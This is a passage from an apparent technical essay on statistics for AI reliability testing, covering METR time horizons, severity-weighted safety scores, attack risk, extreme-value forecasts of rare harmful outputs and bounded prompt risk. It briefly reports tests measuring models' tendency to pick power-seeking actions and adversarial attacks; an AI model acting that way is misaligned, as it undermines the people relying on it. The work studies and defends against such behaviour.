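The research organisation METR publishes a measure with nearly the same form as the passing set. Here ε is the length of a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do it. The cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the statistic is the mean, and c is 0.5. METR fits a curve to show how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, which is the upper end of the passing set. Unlike the size of the set, the horizon doesn't depend on whether the tester measures length in hours or in the logarithm of hours.

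The analogy is imperfect because a tester can brighten the same photograph by different amounts but usually can't make the same task longer. Changing ε therefore means using different tasks, which also changes D. The fitted curve also assumes that the passing set has no gaps.

The horizon depends heavily on c. METR's May 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview are at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. The first figure is a lower limit because METR considers its tasks unsuitable for measuring longer horizons. Lowering the allowed failure rate from 50 to 20 per cent therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five.

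A user might want a 99 per cent success rate. On a logistic curve, the usual choice for such a fit, the task length falls by the same factor, here at least 5.2, each time the odds of success rise fourfold. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50 per cent and 99 to 1 at 99 per cent, so the 99 per cent horizon would be about 4 minutes or less. That extrapolates far beyond the two published points, and a few faulty tasks could distort it, but it shows that the 16-hour figure is a poor guide to the length of task a model can complete dependably.

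The 50 per cent figure also doesn't show whether trying again helps, since the model may solve each 16-hour task half the time or always solve the same half of the tasks.

### Success rate times severity

If the cost of a task can only be 0 or 1, leaving a form unfinished counts the same as deleting a company's database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task instead of only the final result.

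Rabanser and colleagues define safety as

1 − P(violation) · E[severity given a violation].

A violation is a breach of a rule, such as changing a booking without permission. A language model finds the violations and rates their severity as low, medium or high, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average because violations are rare, and averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

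That is a good reason, but the safety score has the same problem, because probability times average severity is the expected severity. The agent in their example would score 0.99, and so would an agent that commits a minor violation, of severity 0.25, in 4 per cent of tasks. CVaR can separate the two only if the tail is narrow enough. At α = 0.05, the tail contains all of both agents' violations, and CVaR is 0.2 for each. At α = 0.01, it is 0.25 for the agent with minor violations and 1 for the agent in their example.

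The severity scale also limits the score, because it counts a catastrophe, however bad, as only four minor slips. Rabanser and colleagues' separate chart of violations by severity is probably more useful. It shows that the newest models commit fewer violations and that wrong charges or refunds are the most common kind. But the chart covers only 26 customer-service tasks. Even if 130 independent runs contained no severe violation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and repeated runs of the same 26 tasks give less information than independent runs.

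Severity can reverse a conclusion about attacks as well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines the risk from an attack as the sum, over all weaknesses, of the probability of exploiting each one times the damage that would result. It shows that total risk falls along with the average success rate if every weakness causes equal damage and each attack exploits only one.

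When attacks differ in the damage they cause, the average success rate and the expected cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose half of all attacks aim at a minor harm with a cost of 1 and half at a severe harm with a cost of 100. With a new defence, the success rate of the minor attacks falls from 9 to 1 per cent, but that of the severe attacks rises from 1 to 2 per cent. The average success rate falls from 5 to 1.5 per cent, while the expected cost per attack rises from 0.55 to 1.01.

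### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that answers billions. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test set.

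One statistic for these tests is a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. It is more informative than a single pass or fail. A prompt with p = 0.0001 looks harmless in nearly every run, but it is much more worrying than one with p = 10⁻¹². When the unwanted behaviour is one exact output, testers can calculate p from the model's word probabilities without repeated sampling.

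Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n prompts in use, each of which corresponds to a statistic of p over prompts:

- The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n prompts. They estimate it by the level that only a share 1/n of prompts reach, which is a quantile.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts with p above a limit such as 0.5, which is a failure probability.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each prompt once. For independently drawn prompts, its expected value is 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the mean.

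All three depend on prompts too rare to appear in the test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate using extreme-value theory. They compute −log(−log p) for each prompt and fit a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of how rare each one is. The line implies that when the worst p is written as a power of ten, the size of its exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst p is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. It would then shrink to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, which gives forecasts of 0.002 and 0.017 for the worst p.

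They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using models from 2024 and test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the values of −log(−log p), was off by 2.4 powers of ten. For behaviour frequency, the extreme-value forecasts were off by about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with three to four for the simpler method.

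Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The extreme-value forecast of the worst query was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues regard 50 per cent as the mark of an unbiased forecast, but even a perfect estimate of the 1/n quantile would be too low about 63 per cent of the time, because the highest of n values exceeds that quantile that often. The 34 per cent figure therefore suggests that their extrapolation tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

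Counting one exact output misses every other way of giving the same dangerous information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt and checked for a telling keyword. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's p would exceed 0.5. They also forecast how likely a model would be to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions under the worst of 100,000 sets of instructions, each assigning it a role such as medical assistant. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above 0.5.

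The forecasts assume that the prompts the model receives in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. This assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's answers or if people start using the model for different things. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which ten prompts the sample contained. The method seems best suited to a stable product with a long record of ordinary use, where the developer can refit the line as new data arrive.

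Wu and Hilton worked on a narrower version of the problem in 2024. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton forecast how often a model would produce one specific token (a word or part of a word) on artificially generated prompts. The newer method handles broader kinds of behaviour but still relies on extrapolation.

### Tail bounds for prompts

A developer who wants a guarantee instead of a forecast can bound a tail statistic directly, though the bound will be looser than a forecast. *Prompt Risk Control* applies this approach to prompts, meaning the standing instructions that a developer places before each user's query. The developer supplies several candidate prompts, a sample of user queries, a cost such as a toxicity score for each response, and a statistic such as the mean or CVaR. The method computes an upper bound on the statistic for each candidate and keeps only those whose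 bound is below a chosen threshold, which may be none of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of the statistic is below the threshold for every candidate it keeps.

The guarantee has to account for the number of candidate prompts, just as a test at several values of ε has to account for the number of values. If a developer splits a 5 per cent chance of error equally among 20 prompts, then showing that fewer than 5 per cent of a prompt's responses are harmful takes 117 responses with none harmful, instead of the 59 needed when testing a single prompt.

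Toxicity scores usually have a fixed maximum, so distribution-free bounds on CVaR can be computed without making one up. But the bound applies only to queries like those in the sample, and a prompt that keeps answers polite for ordinary customers may fail against someone trying to provoke the model. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) continues this work on tail risk.

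Other researchers change the model itself. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that trains a model to improve its worst responses, using CVaR at one fixed tail fraction. Its own method instead trains a single model that takes the desired level of caution as an input, so a hospital and a games company could use the same model with different settings. This training doesn't provide an upper bound by itself, so the tester still has to measure the finished model on fresh queries. Each level of caution is another candidate that needs its own share of the 5 per cent.
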